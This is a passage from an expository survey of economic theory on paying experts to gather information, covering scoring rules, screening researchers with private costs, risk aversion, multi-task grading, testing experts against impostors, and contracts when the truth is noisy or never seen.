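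For the file, this is (1/2 × 1/4)/(1/2) = 1/4. The formula's maximum is 1/2, which it reaches when the prior is even and the file reveals the state.

The best rule is less obvious when the prior is uneven. Suppose success has a prior probability of 0.2, and the file moves it to 0.4 or 0 with equal probability. Paying 1 for any correct prediction gives the consultant no reason to read the file, since he will predict failure whatever he finds. The best rule pays 1 for correctly predicting success but only 1/4 for correctly predicting failure. If he doesn't read the file, his expected payment is 0.2 whichever he predicts. If he does, he predicts failure at a belief of 0 and success at a belief of 0.4, even though he still thinks failure is more likely. His expected payment rises to 0.325, so the incentive to read is 0.125, compared with 0.04 under the quadratic rule.

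The firm learns from the expert's bet only whether the evidence raised or lowered the probability of success. If it also wants to know his updated probability, it can base a small share of the payment on a strictly proper scoring rule, which barely weakens his incentive to investigate.

### What the firm has to know

The file determines how far the belief rises on average, and the rule only multiplies that rise by k. The firm should therefore make k as large as the cap allows. If it knows the prior, it can choose this rule without knowing how good the file is.

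The firm has to know the prior. If it puts the kink at 0.55 when the prior is 0.5, the incentive in the first example falls from 0.25 to 0.18. In *Trustworthy AI*, a dissertation that extends this work, Wu (2025) proves that misjudging the prior by ε reduces the incentive by at most 3ε. Wu adds that the firm can estimate the prior from other experts' past reports, even if some experts learned more than others. By Bayes plausibility, each expert's honest reports average to the prior.

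The quadratic rule doesn't use the prior, which can make its incentive much weaker than the best rule's. Li and colleagues prove that if the best rule would give an incentive of c, the quadratic rule guarantees only c², and our file is one of the worst cases. When c is 0.01, the guarantee is 0.0001. But no single rule that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 32c², so the quadratic rule is a reasonable choice for a firm that knows very little.

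### Betting on more than two states

With three or more states, the best rule takes the form of a bet. The firm sets a budget β between 0 and 1. The consultant then chooses a payment between 0 and 1 for each state, with an average under the prior of at most β. His best choice is to put the full payment of 1 on the state whose probability has risen by the largest factor, then on the next, until he uses up the budget. With two states, a prior of 0.2 and a budget of 0.2, he can choose a payment of 1 after success or 1/4 after failure, as in the rule above.

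The best budget now depends on the signal as well as the prior. For example, the game may end in a win, a loss or a tie, all equally likely. One study reveals the result, while another rules out one incorrect result and leaves the other two equally likely.

| Budget | Incentive if the study reveals the result | Incentive if it rules out one result |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
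| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A budget of 1/3 pays for a bet on one result, which suits someone who will know the answer, and a budget of 2/3 pays for a bet on two results. Wu shows that the incentive is concave in the budget, and it is zero at budgets of 0 and 1, so a budget of 1/2 always gives at least half of the largest possible incentive.

Wu also finds that a firm may want to ask for more than it needs. Suppose sales will be 0, 50 or 100 units with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the file reveals only whether they will be 50. Expected sales are 50 whatever the file contains, so if the firm asked only for expected sales, it could give the consultant no incentive to read the file. If he could bet on the full distribution with a budget of 1/2, the incentive would be 1/2. This file is useless to a firm that cares only about expected sales, but Wu proves that the gap between the two incentives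 can be almost as wide for files that slightly change expected sales.

### Fewer ways to deviate

Suppose the firm knows that reading the first file costs the consultant 1/16, and it wants to pay him as little as possible without using fines. It can reduce the bet's payment for a correct prediction to 1/4. Reading then adds exactly 1/16 to his expected pay, and the firm pays 3/16 on average. The same information cost the firm 3/8 when the consultant could choose any experiment.

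The free-choice consultant needed a reward of 1/2 because at 1/4 he would have run a weaker test. A test that is right five times in eight costs him 1/64 and adds 1/32 to his expected pay, for a net gain of 1/64, while the balanced test gives him no net gain. The reader of the file cannot switch to a weaker test. Wu reports that Papireddygari and Waggoner, who minimise the expected payment instead of maximising the incentive, also get a V-shaped rule.

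But the firm can buy from the reader only the information he happens to have. If it raises the reward from 1/4 to 1, the free-choice consultant investigates until he is certain, while the reader learns no more than before and keeps the extra payment.

### A cautious reader

Liu and Saona find that an expert who dislikes risk isn't always harder to motivate, even though the payment for looking is a gamble. They take a file with posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4, pay 1 for a correct prediction, and give the expert exponential utility, with a coefficient θ that increases with his dislike of risk. The table gives each gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount he would accept in its place.

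| θ | Value without looking | Value with looking, before its cost | Incentive to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 0.69 | 0.415 | 0.678 | 0.263 |
| 2 | 0.283 | 0.523 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.137 | 0.273 | 0.136 |

For small θ, the certainty equivalent is roughly the average payment minus θ/2 times its variance. The payment has a variance of 1/4 for a guess that is right half the time, and 3/16 for a prediction that is right three times in four. A little risk aversion therefore hurts an agent who guesses more than one who looks, and the incentive to look rises. A very cautious agent cares almost only about the worst outcome, which is zero whether or not he looks, so the incentive eventually falls towards zero.

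Liu and Saona's best rule for a cautious agent still needs only two reports, one for beliefs above the prior and one for beliefs below it. Its payments depend only on the prior and θ. When the prior is 1/2, the rule pays 1 for a correct prediction at every θ, so the firm doesn't need to know how cautious the agent is.

At other priors, the firm has to be more careful. Return to the prior of 0.2, with posteriors of 0.4 and 0. For a risk-neutral consultant, adding 3/4 to both payments after a failure is a bet on the state and leaves the incentive at 0.125. For a cautious one, the addition matters. At θ = 0.69, Liu and Saona's formulas convert the two versions into these payments:

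| | Without the addition | With the addition |
|---|---|---|
| "Higher than the prior": after success, after failure | 1, 0 | 1, 0.678 |
| "Lower than the prior": after success, after failure | 0, 0.193 | 0, 1 |
| Incentive to look | 0.104 | 0.159 |
| Average payment to a consultant who looks | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The addition guarantees at least 0.678 to a consultant who reads the file and bets on success, who would otherwise get nothing six times in ten. It raises the incentive by half but triples the firm's average bill. Li and colleagues cap the largest payment and ignore the average, so a firm that watches its total spending might well prefer the weaker incentive.

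### Unknown signals and repeated samples

The kink should be at the consultant's starting belief, which the firm may not know, perhaps because he has already skimmed the file. Suppose he starts either at 1/4, and reading will move him to 0 or 1/2, or at 3/4, and reading will move him to 1/2 or 1. A V with its kink at 1/2 gives him no incentive to read in either case, because both possible posteriors lie on the same arm of the V.

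In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) look for the rule that maximizes the smallest incentive in such a set. They cap an honest agent's expected payment, so G must lie between 0 and 1, but a single payment may exceed 1 or be negative. In this example, the best G is zero between 1/4 and 3/4 and rises linearly to 1 at each end. It gives an incentive of 1/2 in both cases. A quadratic G that also runs from 0 to 1 gives 1/4. Chen and Yu prove that for any finite set of possible signals, some best G is piecewise linear, and give an efficient way to compute it.

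An expert who learns in many small steps needs a payment rule that is curved at every belief. If a small step has variance v, the incentive to take it is about v/2 times the curvature of G. Chen and Yu find that when the firm knows only that the steps are small, the quadratic rule is best in the limit, because its curvature, and so the incentive for a given variance, is the same at every belief.

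Suppose the expert must give the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow, and he can flip it today. If he puts that probability at q after n flips, the next flip changes his estimate with a variance of about q(1 − q)/n². The logarithmic rule has a curvature of 1/(q(1 − q)), which cancels the q(1 − q) in the variance. The rule therefore gives the same incentive for the next flip whatever the coin's bias, and Chen and Yu show that it is the best smooth rule in this case.

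In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) instead look for the rule that gives the smallest error. Their expert pays a fixed cost per flip and chooses when to stop. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) summarises it, they define an index that measures the expected error of the expert's final report under each proper rule, then find the one rule with the best index. Their simulations suggest that the index is also useful outside the cases where they can prove it works.

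Under the quadratic rule, one more flip after n flips adds roughly q(1 − q)/n² to the expert's expected pay. If a flip costs 0.0001 and the coin is close to fair, he stops after about 50 flips, and his estimate is typically off by 0.07. To halve that error, the firm needs 200 flips, which requires multiplying every payment by sixteen.

The principal's goal can also change the shape of the payment rule. Liu and Saona describe a 2026 paper by Fan Wu in which the agent chooses how precisely to measure a continuous quantity, and the principal wants as much precision as a capped payment can buy. The best rule pays the whole budget if the report is close enough to the truth, and nothing otherwise.

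### Several tasks

Li and colleagues began with a classroom problem. Students grade each other's work, and the instructor grades their grading by comparing it with her own marks. A marking scheme usually has several elements, and the natural method is to score the grading on each element separately and add up the scores.

This can be a very weak incentive. Suppose there are ten elements, each equally likely to be right or wrong. For each element, a student who reads the work carefully has an independent one in ten chance of discovering which it is. If each correct mark is worth 0.1, careful reading adds only 0.05 to the expected score, because the careful student on average discovers one answer and still guesses the other nine. If the student can instead stake the whole score on a single element chosen after reading, careful reading adds 0.33, because it gives a 65 percent chance of discovering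 at least one answer.

Li and colleagues prove that when the distribution of posteriors is symmetric, it is optimal to score only the element where the student has the most surprising information. Wu shows that in other cases, a rule of this kind achieves at least an eighth of the best possible incentive. Scoring the elements separately can do worse by a factor proportional to the number of elements.

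This answer assumes that the student either reads everything or reads nothing. In *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) let the student decide separately whether to study each element. Staking the whole score on one answer then gives the student little reason to study every element. If studying an element reveals its answer half the time, a student who plans to study nine will almost certainly learn at least one answer. Studying the tenth adds only 0.0005 to the expected score, compared with 0.025 under separate scoring.

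Hartline and colleagues therefore use threshold rules, under which the agent must get some number of answers right rather than one. They also use rules that add up the scores on separate tasks and cut off the total at zero and at the budget. The cut-off can give the agent a reason to misreport even if the rule for each task is proper, so they have to choose those rules by how they work once the total is cut off. Wu describes the problem as a strategic version of packing a knapsack, in which the principal tries to fit the most valuable set of tasks into a limited budget of incentives.

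### Looking for a red flag

Investigations also take time, and beliefs drift during them. In *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, Li and Libgober (2023) consider an analyst who searches a company's accounts for a red flag before his client buys the company. Searching takes effort each period, and the client sees neither his work nor what he finds. He can also invent a flag. The client has a reward of fixed value, such as an endorsement, and wants to keep him searching for as long as possible. She could ask for one report at the end, or let him report at any time and vary the reward.

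Suppose the company is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and an unsound one shows a flag with probability 0.2 in each week of searching. After five weeks without a flag, the analyst thinks the company is sound with probability 0.75. A V-shaped rule designed for that belief would cut the reward for correctly reporting "sound" to about a third. This suggests the client should lower that reward as the weeks pass.

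But an analyst who expects the cut has less reason to search in the earlier weeks, because he will report "sound" if he finds nothing. Li and Libgober prove that in this case a single report at the end, with a fixed rule, gets as much effort as any contract. The same holds when a flag settles the question, when only one kind of flag exists, or when the absence of a flag carries no information.

If inconclusive flags can point either way and beliefs drift strongly enough while no flag appears, the client may do better with rewards that fall over time than with any single-report rule. Rewards that rise over time don't help, because the analyst would stop working, wait, and then claim a discovery.

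Even when one final report is enough, the best rule may guarantee the analyst some payment if his prediction is wrong. A safe option like this would mostly reward ignorance if he decided only once whether to look. But he decides repeatedly, and as his belief moves, a report that was a safe compromise in the first week may become one of his more extreme options by the tenth.

### Finding out the costs by trial

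A firm that hires the same consultant repeatedly can learn how large an incentive he needs to investigate. With the first file, a reward of 0.2 for a correct prediction gives him an incentive of 0.05, and a reward of 0.3 gives him 0.075. If his predictions are right half the time at the lower reward and three-quarters of the time at the higher one, his cost of investigating must lie between 0.05 and 0.075.

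*Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies the general problem, in which the agent has a finite list of experiments and the principal knows neither their costs nor how informative they are. In each round she announces a scoring rule, he picks an experiment and reports, and the state is revealed before she pays. The paper adapts a standard method for learning by trial, which keeps optimistic estimates of untested options so that the principal doesn't abandon a good one too early. It proves that the resulting algorithm needs relatively few rounds.

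*Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification in Online Principal-Agent Information Acquisition* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2025) studies a principal who cares more about ending up with a nearly optimal scoring rule than about her profits along the way. One of its algorithms runs until she can be as confident as she wishes that she has found such a rule, and the other looks for the best rule it can find within a fixed number of rounds.

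In both models, the agent responds only to the rule offered in the current round. But a consultant who realised the firm was estimating his costs might leave a few files unread at first so that it would offer him more for the rest.

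## When the expert knows his costs or his evidence better than the principal

A firm that hires a consultant only once can't learn his costs by trial and error. It can ask him, but he will exaggerate if reporting higher costs gets him higher pay. The usual remedy, which economists call screening, is to offer him several jobs at different prices, designed so that the one he chooses reveals his costs.

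In the running example, the principal earns 2 if her action matches the state and nothing otherwise. Suppose half of the researchers she might meet have a cost of 4(x − 1/2)² for reaching a belief x, and the other half have a cost of 6(x − 1/2)². Each researcher knows his own cost function, but she doesn't. For now she can see which experiment he runs, so he can hide only his costs.

If she knew his cost, she would buy the balanced test with posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4 from the cheap researcher and pay him 1/4, as in the earlier case where every experiment cost four times as much. With the expensive researcher, posteriors at a distance d from 1/2 would earn her 1 + 2d − 6d² after paying him. This is highest at d = 1/6, so she would ask for posteriors of 1/3 and 2/3 and pay him 1/6.

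This pair of offers fails when she can't tell the cheap researcher from the expensive one. The smaller job pays 1/6 but costs the cheap researcher only 4/36, or 1/9, so he can keep 1/18 by posing as the expensive researcher, while the job she meant for him leaves him nothing.

### The inflated multiplier

Let D be the average squared distance of the posteriors from 1/2 in the smaller job. The expensive researcher will refuse this job unless it pays 6D. A cheap researcher who takes it spends 4D and keeps 2D, so the principal must also leave him a rent of 2D on the larger job to get him to take that one instead.

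A bigger smaller job therefore costs her twice. Each unit of D adds 6 to her bill when the researcher is expensive and 2 when he is cheap. The two kinds are equally likely, so she should choose the smaller job as if the expensive researcher's multiplier were 8. In general, if a share α of researchers are cheap, the inflated multiplier is

θ₁ + [α/(1 − α)] × (θ₁ − θ₂),

where θ₁ is the expensive researcher's true multiplier and θ₂ the cheap one's. With a multiplier of 8 the best distance is 1/8, so the expensive researcher runs a test with posteriors of 3/8 and 5/8 and gets 6/64, or 3/32. The cheap researcher still runs the test with posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4. He gets his cost of 1/4 plus a rent of 2/64, which makes 9/32.

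| What the principal does | Cheap researcher | Expensive researcher | Her average net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the costs | {1/4, 3/4} for 1/4 | {1/3, 2/3} for 1/6 | 1.208 |
| Asks for the same tests without knowing the costs | {1/4, 3/4} for 11/36 | {1/3, 2/3} for 1/6 | 1.181 |
| Offers the best menu | {1/4, 3/4} for 9/32 | {3/8, 5/8} for 3/32 | 1.188 |
| Hires only cheap researchers | {1/4, 3/4} for 1/4 | None | 1.125 |

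The expensive researcher doesn't want to pose as a cheap one, because the larger job would cost him 3/8 and pay only 9/32. The principal therefore has no reason to distort the larger job.

The distortion grows with the share of cheap researchers, because more of them collect the rent. If nine in ten are cheap, the expensive researcher's multiplier rises to 24, and his test moves the belief only to about 0.46 or 0.54.

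The expert's rent comes from differences in cost. Yoder points out that if better researchers could run more kinds of experiment, but each experiment cost the same no matter who ran it, the principal could pay that cost and keep the whole surplus.

### Cheaper researchers learn more

Yoder studies any number of cost levels, with two states. The inflated multiplier for each level depends on the gap to the next lower level and on how many researchers have lower costs. For example, if true multipliers of 4, 5 and 6 are equally likely, the inflated ones are 4, 6 and 8.

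Sometimes the inflated multipliers don't rise with the true ones. Suppose a tenth of researchers have a multiplier of 5 and the rest are split equally between 4 and 6. The formula then gives 9.5 for the middle group and about 7.2 for the most expensive one, so the principal would like the middle group to do the least research. She can't achieve this with any menu, because a researcher with lower costs always finds the bigger job relatively more attractive. Her best option is to give both groups the same job, based on their average inflated multiplier of about 7.6.

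Yoder proves that under the best menu a cheaper researcher's experiment is at least as informative as a more expensive one's in Blackwell's sense, which is a much stronger result than that he spends more. To see why with two states, suppose the cheaper researcher sometimes ended at a belief strictly between the expensive researcher's two posteriors. Splitting that belief into those two posteriors can't reduce the principal's payoff at the expensive researcher's cost multiplier, because otherwise she would have merged them. At the cheaper researcher's lower multiplier the split costs less, so she would strictly gain from it, and his experiment would not be the best one. His posteriors must therefore lie on or outside the expensive researcher's.

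The same argument shows that private costs make every researcher except the one with the lowest cost run a less informative experiment than he would if the principal knew his cost. Economists call this loss of information garbling. It also hurts people outside the contract. Another firm that launches only above 65 percent could have used the test that reaches 2/3 (about 67 percent), but not one that stops at 5/8 (62.5 percent).

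### Paying for results again

When the principal knew the agent's costs, she could buy an experiment at first-best cost by paying for its verified result. When his costs are private, the agent can cheat in new ways by mixing results from different jobs in one test. Suppose she pays 3/32 for a posterior of 3/8 or 5/8, 9/32 for 1/4 or 3/4, and nothing for any other posterior. A high-cost agent could design a test that ends at 3/8 with probability 2/3 and at 3/4 with probability 1/3. He would collect 5/32 on average but spend 6/32, so he would lose 1/32. A low-cost agent would net 1/32 from the same test, which is what he earns from his own job.

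These payments work, and they cost the principal no more than the menu. Yoder's general contract builds them outwards from the prior. For results close to the prior, it reimburses costs at the expensive researcher's rate, here 6d². For results below 3/8 or above 5/8, it switches to the cheap researcher's rate and adds just enough to keep the cheap researcher indifferent between the two jobs, which gives 4d² + 1/32. Yoder proves that with two states the principal never loses by paying for results instead of methods, for any behaviour she would want.

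A principal who pays only for results can't induce everything she could if she saw the method, but she wouldn't want the behaviour she loses. For example, the strict test and the balanced test cost the same, so a principal who sees the method could assign one to each kind of researcher. Yoder shows that payment for results alone can't sort the researchers this way, because neither test is more informative than the other.

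Yoder applies the theory to two kinds of contract. In 2020 and 2021 the US government's Operation Warp Speed paid Moderna and Novavax a fixed fee for vaccine trials and reimbursed the costs it could observe. These contracts were methods-based because they described the trial designs. Moderna had never run a late-stage trial and initially resisted parts of the design as too burdensome, which suggests it had costs that the government could neither observe nor infer from the company's record. The contracts contained no menu, but Yoder interprets the bargaining that preceded them as the screening.

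His other application is to lawyers. In 2018 the state of Georgia hired outside counsel to investigate firms in the opioid market, for a fee that depended on how much the state recovered. If stronger evidence for a claim always brings a larger settlement, a contingency fee can copy any payment for results, so a client loses nothing by using one. But the fee may have to fall over some range as the settlement rises. In the running example, the best payments without fines give more for strong evidence against a claim than for weak evidence against it, even though the strong evidence leads to a smaller settlement.

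### More than two states

The argument about splitting beliefs still holds with three states, but it implies less. The low-cost researcher's posteriors can't lie strictly inside the triangle formed by the high-cost researcher's, but the region they span can still leave out part of that triangle. In that case, neither experiment is more informative than the other.

*Contracting with Heterogeneous Researchers* gives an example with three equally likely states and an entropy cost, which is multiplied by 2 for the cheap researcher and by 9/4 for the expensive one. Under the best menu, the expensive researcher's study sometimes raises the probability of the third state to 0.490. The cheap researcher spends more, but his study never raises it above 0.479. A client who would act only if that probability exceeded 0.48 would therefore prefer the expensive researcher's study.

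The weaker pattern still holds: researchers with lower costs always run costlier experiments. Paying for results also still works if the contract can depend on the cost the researcher reports. He reports his cost and is assigned an experiment. The principal then pays him the menu price if the result is one that experiment can produce, and a very low or negative amount otherwise. The paper compares this to a grant application, which usually includes a budget.

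If the principal can pay only for the result, she needs a further condition. With two kinds of researcher and three states, the cost of each of the cheap researcher's posteriors must lie on or above the plane that passes through the cost curve at the expensive researcher's three posteriors. Otherwise the expensive researcher would profit by adding one of the cheap researcher's results to his own experiment. The paper proves that this condition is exactly what she needs when every experiment has as many posteriors as there are states. The three-state example satisfies the condition, so she loses nothing there by paying only for results.

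### Researchers who can invest in lower costs

So far, chance has determined whether a researcher has low costs. But he can improve his odds by buying equipment or building a database before he knows how hard a particular study will be. In Wang's model, he can make this investment secretly after the principal posts her menu, and he does so only if the menu rewards low-cost researchers enough.

In the running example, suppose the investment raises the researcher's chance of having low costs from 1/2 to 3/4. The original menu gives a low-cost researcher 1/32 more than a high-cost one, so the extra 1/4 chance is worth 1/128 to him. He won't invest if doing so costs 1/72. To get him to invest, the principal must widen the gap to 1/18, which means paying 11/36 for the larger job.

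She had shrunk the expensive researcher's job to reduce the cheap researcher's rent. When investment is also hidden, she has to pay the cheap researcher 1/18 in any case, so she no longer has a reason to shrink the job. The expensive researcher can then run the test with posteriors of 1/3 and 2/3, just as he would if she knew his cost.

The principal is willing to pay for the investment only if it costs at most 1/72. It would raise the total surplus at any cost up to 1/48, but she forgoes it between 1/72 and 1/48 because part of the gain goes to the researcher. Wang proves that the principal never encourages too much investment when there are two cost levels, but she may when there are three, because some differences in pay encourage investment more cheaply than others.

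Investment can also change the form of the experiment. In Wang's main example, the principal has one safe action and two risky ones, and the safe action is best near the prior of 1/2. She would choose the safe action whatever a weak test found, so she wants either a fairly decisive study or none. But if the investment costs little, the menu can give the high-cost researcher only a little research to do, because any more would raise the low-cost researcher's rent above what the investment requires.

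The best solution is to run a decisive study some of the time. This gives three posteriors, about 0.19, 1/2 and 0.81, even though there are only two states, as in the earlier coin-toss example with a capped cost. It is hard to get the researcher to run this experiment by paying him according to its results. If all three results pay the same, he will end at 1/2 as often as he can, since reaching that belief costs him nothing. Wang shows that no payment based on the posterior alone can make this experiment the researcher's only best choice.

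### An expert who already has an opinion

An expert may also know more than the principal about the state itself. *Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026) studies a buyer who must choose one of two actions and loses 1 if the action doesn't match the state. The motivating case is a firm deciding whether a task belongs in a dataset for evaluating AI systems. The expert has a private opinion about whether the task measures the intended ability, and he can look for proof.

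The expert's opinion is the probability x he assigns to the first state. The buyer considers all values of x from 0 to 1 equally likely. He reports an opinion, then secretly picks one state to investigate and an effort q between 0 and 1, at a cost of kq²/2. If the state he picked is the true one, he has probability q of finding a certificate that proves it. He can hide a certificate but can't forge one. The buyer pays him based on the opinion he reports and any certificate he shows, and she can't fine him.

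If the buyer knew the expert's opinion, she would want him to investigate the state he thinks less likely. Suppose he gives the first state a probability of 0.2 and would search with an effort of 1/2. A certificate for the first state would change her choice, so searching for one cuts her chance of a mistake from 0.2 to 0.1. Searching for the second state leaves that chance at 0.2, because a certificate would only confirm her choice and finding nothing would still leave the second state likelier. Searching for the likelier state helps her only if he works so hard (here, with an effort above 3/4) that finding nothing makes the other state likelier.

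The expert prefers to search for the state he thinks is more likely, because he is more likely to find a certificate that pays. Offering different rewards for reporting a low x and a high x doesn't help, because he can report whichever x brings the reward he expects to collect. Zou proves that experts who search for the first state always think it at least as likely as experts who search for the second state do.

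The size of the reward causes a similar conflict. Experts who search for the same state report their opinions honestly only if the reward is at least as high for those who think that state more likely. The buyer would rather pay more to those who think it less likely, so she does best by offering them all the same reward. A menu that depends on the reported opinion therefore doesn't benefit her, whereas a menu does when researchers differ in their costs. She still uses the report when she interprets a failed search.

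She then has to decide which certificates to reward, and the answer changes with k:

| Cost of searching | Best rewards | What experts do |
|---|---|---|
| k below about 0.10 | The same for either certificate | Search hard for the state they think likelier |
| k from about 0.10 to 0.28 | A high reward for one certificate only | All search for the rewarded state, some with full effort |
| k above about 0.28 | A low reward for one certificate only | All search for the rewarded state, none with full effort |

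When searching is easy, a modest reward induces so much effort that a failed search is informative, and it hardly matters which state the expert picked. When searching is harder, the buyer drops the reward for one state, even though the two states matter equally to her. Experts who favour the unrewarded state then have to look for evidence against their own opinion, which is the evidence she values. At the switch, the reward rises from about 0.161 to 0.185, but the chance that she has to pay it falls from 0.734 to 0.449. Her average payment therefore falls by roughly 30 percent, which exactly offsets the loss from her extra mistakes.

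At the next switch, near k = 0.28, the best reward drops abruptly from about 0.35 to 0.08. Some experts who already favour the rewarded state then search so little that finding nothing would not change the buyer's mind. They still collect the reward when they find a certificate, although it only confirms the choice she would have made anyway. She accepts this because the same reward buys useful searches from other experts.

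As Zou acknowledges, the clear-cut conflict between buyer and expert depends on having only two states and two actions. Assuming that certificates prove the state outright is also a strong assumption for judgments about quality, where evidence usually accumulates gradually.

### Telling experts from impostors

A principal may not know whether the person she is hiring can investigate. She wants a contract that every real expert accepts and an impostor refuses. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, show that this is impossible if expertise consists only of what the expert already believes. If experts accept a contract whatever they believe, their best expected payoff from it is never negative. An impostor with the same belief as an expert expects the same payoff, so he accepts too. Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni proved a version of this result in 2007.

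The answer changes if an expert is someone who can find out more. Whitmeyer and Zhang cite forecasting tournaments in which people who revised their predictions more often also consulted more information and became more accurate over time. Their initial accuracy was unrelated to how often they revised.

One contract pays a person, asks him to name the outcome he considers least likely, and fines him if that outcome happens. In an example, one of two theories is true. One gives the first outcome a probability of 3/4, and the other gives it 1/4. A pilot study, which only an expert can run, points to the correct theory three times in four. Suppose the study costs 50, the payment is 375 and the fine is 800.

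An impostor who thinks the outcomes equally likely expects to pay the fine half the time, so he would lose 25 on average and refuses. An expert with the same belief runs the study and names the outcome its result makes less likely. He pays the fine three times in eight, which costs him 300 on average, and he nets 25 after paying for the study. An expert with a more lopsided belief can accept without running the study, because he already knows which outcome to name.

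Unfortunately, an impostor with a lopsided belief can do the same. With these payments, he refuses only if he gives the first outcome a probability between about 47 and 53 percent. Raising the payment and the fine together widens this range, but never beyond 37.5 to 62.5 percent. The contract therefore deters only impostors whose beliefs are fairly close to even.

Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can make an impostor refuse at every belief. If an impostor expected a loss from the contract at every belief, an expert would expect one too, before and after any investigation, and would also refuse.

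Screening can still work if the impostor can learn a little. Suppose he has a free but weaker study that points to the correct theory five times in eight. Starting from even odds, it lowers his chance of paying the fine from 8/16 to 7/16, while the expert's study lowers it to 6/16. A payment of 375 and a fine of 800 no longer separate them, since both net 25 after the cost of the expert's study. With a payment of 675 and a fine of 1,600, the expert still nets 25 and the impostor loses 25. The fine must be large enough that the expert's lower chance of paying it saves him more, on average, than his study costs.

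The need for large fines is the main practical weakness. If the principal can't fine anyone, an impostor loses nothing by accepting the contract, so he always will. If she can hire several forecasters, she may be able to use them against each other. In *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (2019), a tester compares competing forecasts and exploits each forecaster's uncertainty about what the others know.

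## When the truth is never seen or cannot be paid on

Most of the contracts so far pay the expert according to the truth once it is known, but that isn't always possible. Azrieli (2021), in *Monitoring experts*, gives the examples of an expert who assesses a plan to slow global warming, a pollster who estimates public opinion, and a referee who judges a paper for a journal. The effects of the plan may take decades to appear, and nobody may ever learn for certain whether the pollster or the referee was right.

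Suppose the principal can't verify the expert's findings either. The expert's pay can then depend only on his report and on events unrelated to the state, such as a coin toss. The expected payment for any given report doesn't depend on what he believes, so he can choose the best-paid report from the contract alone and does no research. Whitmeyer and Zhang call this case "hopeless". Azrieli (2022), in *Delegated expertise: Implementability with peer-monitoring*, likewise finds that a decision maker typically can't motivate a single expert who is free to misreport.

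To get any further, the principal needs to base payment on something correlated with the state that the expert doesn't control. Sometimes she sees the state but can't write it into a contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang cite Kleiner and Whitmeyer, who show that in this case a principal with enough money can come close to the usual contracts by using a mediator. The expert occasionally learns almost everything, and the principal pays a penalty if his findings suggest that she lied about the state.

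### A noisy check of the principal's own

In Xia's model, the firm bases the consultant's pay on noisy signs such as early sales. Suppose early sales are good with probability 0.8 if the product will succeed and 0.2 if it will fail. The firm wants the balanced test, with posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4, and can't fine the consultant.

The cheapest contract pays the expert a if his report and early sales agree, and nothing otherwise. In either state, a correct report earns him 0.8a on average and a wrong one 0.2a. The difference, 0.6a, has to be 1/2, as it was when the firm could see the state, so a must be 5/6. The balanced test is right three times in four, so report and sales agree with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The firm pays 0.65 × 5/6 = 13/24 on average, compared with 3/8 when it could see the state.

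The extra 1/6 comes from wrong reports. When the firm could see the state, a wrong report earned nothing. Now early sales match a wrong report one time in five, so it earns the consultant an expected 1/5 × 5/6 = 1/6 in either state. He can expect this amount whatever he learns, so it adds to his rent without giving him a reason to work.

| How often early sales are right | Payment when report and sales agree | Average payment |
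|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.438 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.542 |
| 70% | 1.25 | 0.750 |
| 60% | 2.50 | 1.375 |
| 55% | 5.00 | 2.625 |

Xia proves that with two states, any check that carries some information can induce any experiment the agent can afford to run, but the required payment may be very high, as the table shows. In the running example, the balanced test raises the principal's expected earnings by only 1/2, so when early sales are right 80 percent of the time, she would rather hire nobody than buy it. Among studies that are equally reliable in both states, the best one for her is right seven times in twelve and leaves her with 1.014, compared with 1 if she hires nobody. If early sales are right 75 percent of the time or less, no such study is worth buying.

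If the firm can fine the consultant, noise doesn't raise its average cost. It can deduct 23/48 from every payment, so that he receives 17/48 when report and sales agree and pays 23/48 when they don't. His average pay is then 1/16, the first-best cost. His income varies more than it would if the firm could see the state. That would matter to a consultant who dislikes risk, but Xia's agent cares only about the average.

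Xia assumes that the agent can learn about early sales only by learning about the state. If a real consultant could find out directly how the first month would go, perhaps by asking shops what they had ordered, he would do that instead. The firm would then get a good forecast of early sales, but it would learn only as much about the product's future as early sales reveal.

### Experiments that no payment can induce

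With three or more states, some experiments may be impossible to buy. The questioner who wanted to know only about ties asked for a study that moves the probability of a tie to 2/3 or 1/6 and keeps a win and a loss equally likely. Suppose she never learns the score but can hear whether the home crowd leaves cheering, which happens with probability 0.8 after a win, 0.5 after a tie and 0.2 after a loss.

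If the probability of a tie after the study is 2/3, the probability of cheering is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the probability of a tie is 1/6, the probability of cheering is still 0.5. The respondent's findings therefore never change what he expects to earn from any report, so he won't run the study however much she offers.

Xia's general condition starts from the payments that would work if the principal could see the state. In this example, reporting 2/3 would have to pay 7/8 more than reporting 1/6 after a tie, and 5/8 less after a win or a loss. The questioner must choose payments for "cheering" and "no cheering" that produce these differences on average in each state. She can't, because the average payment after a tie is always halfway between the averages after a win and after a loss.

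The check can be written as a matrix with a row for each state, a column for each result, and the probabilities as entries. The lists of average payments that the principal can generate, one number per state, form its column space. Xia proves that she can induce an experiment if and only if, for every two of its posteriors, the difference between the agent's marginal costs at them lies in that space. (For experiments that rule out a state, he also assumes that doing so has an infinite marginal cost.) With the quadratic cost from the tie example, the questioner can buy studies that leave the probability of a tie at 1/3 and shift only the chances of a win and a loss. Her respondent behaves like the one Savage worried about, who ignores ties, but here she can't correct him by choosing a better scoring rule.

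The principal can induce every affordable experiment if no row of the table is a weighted combination of the others. This holds, for example, if the check usually points to the true state and is otherwise equally likely to give any other result. But it is not enough that each state has its own most likely result. Xia gives an example with these probabilities, rounded here:

| State | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
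|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
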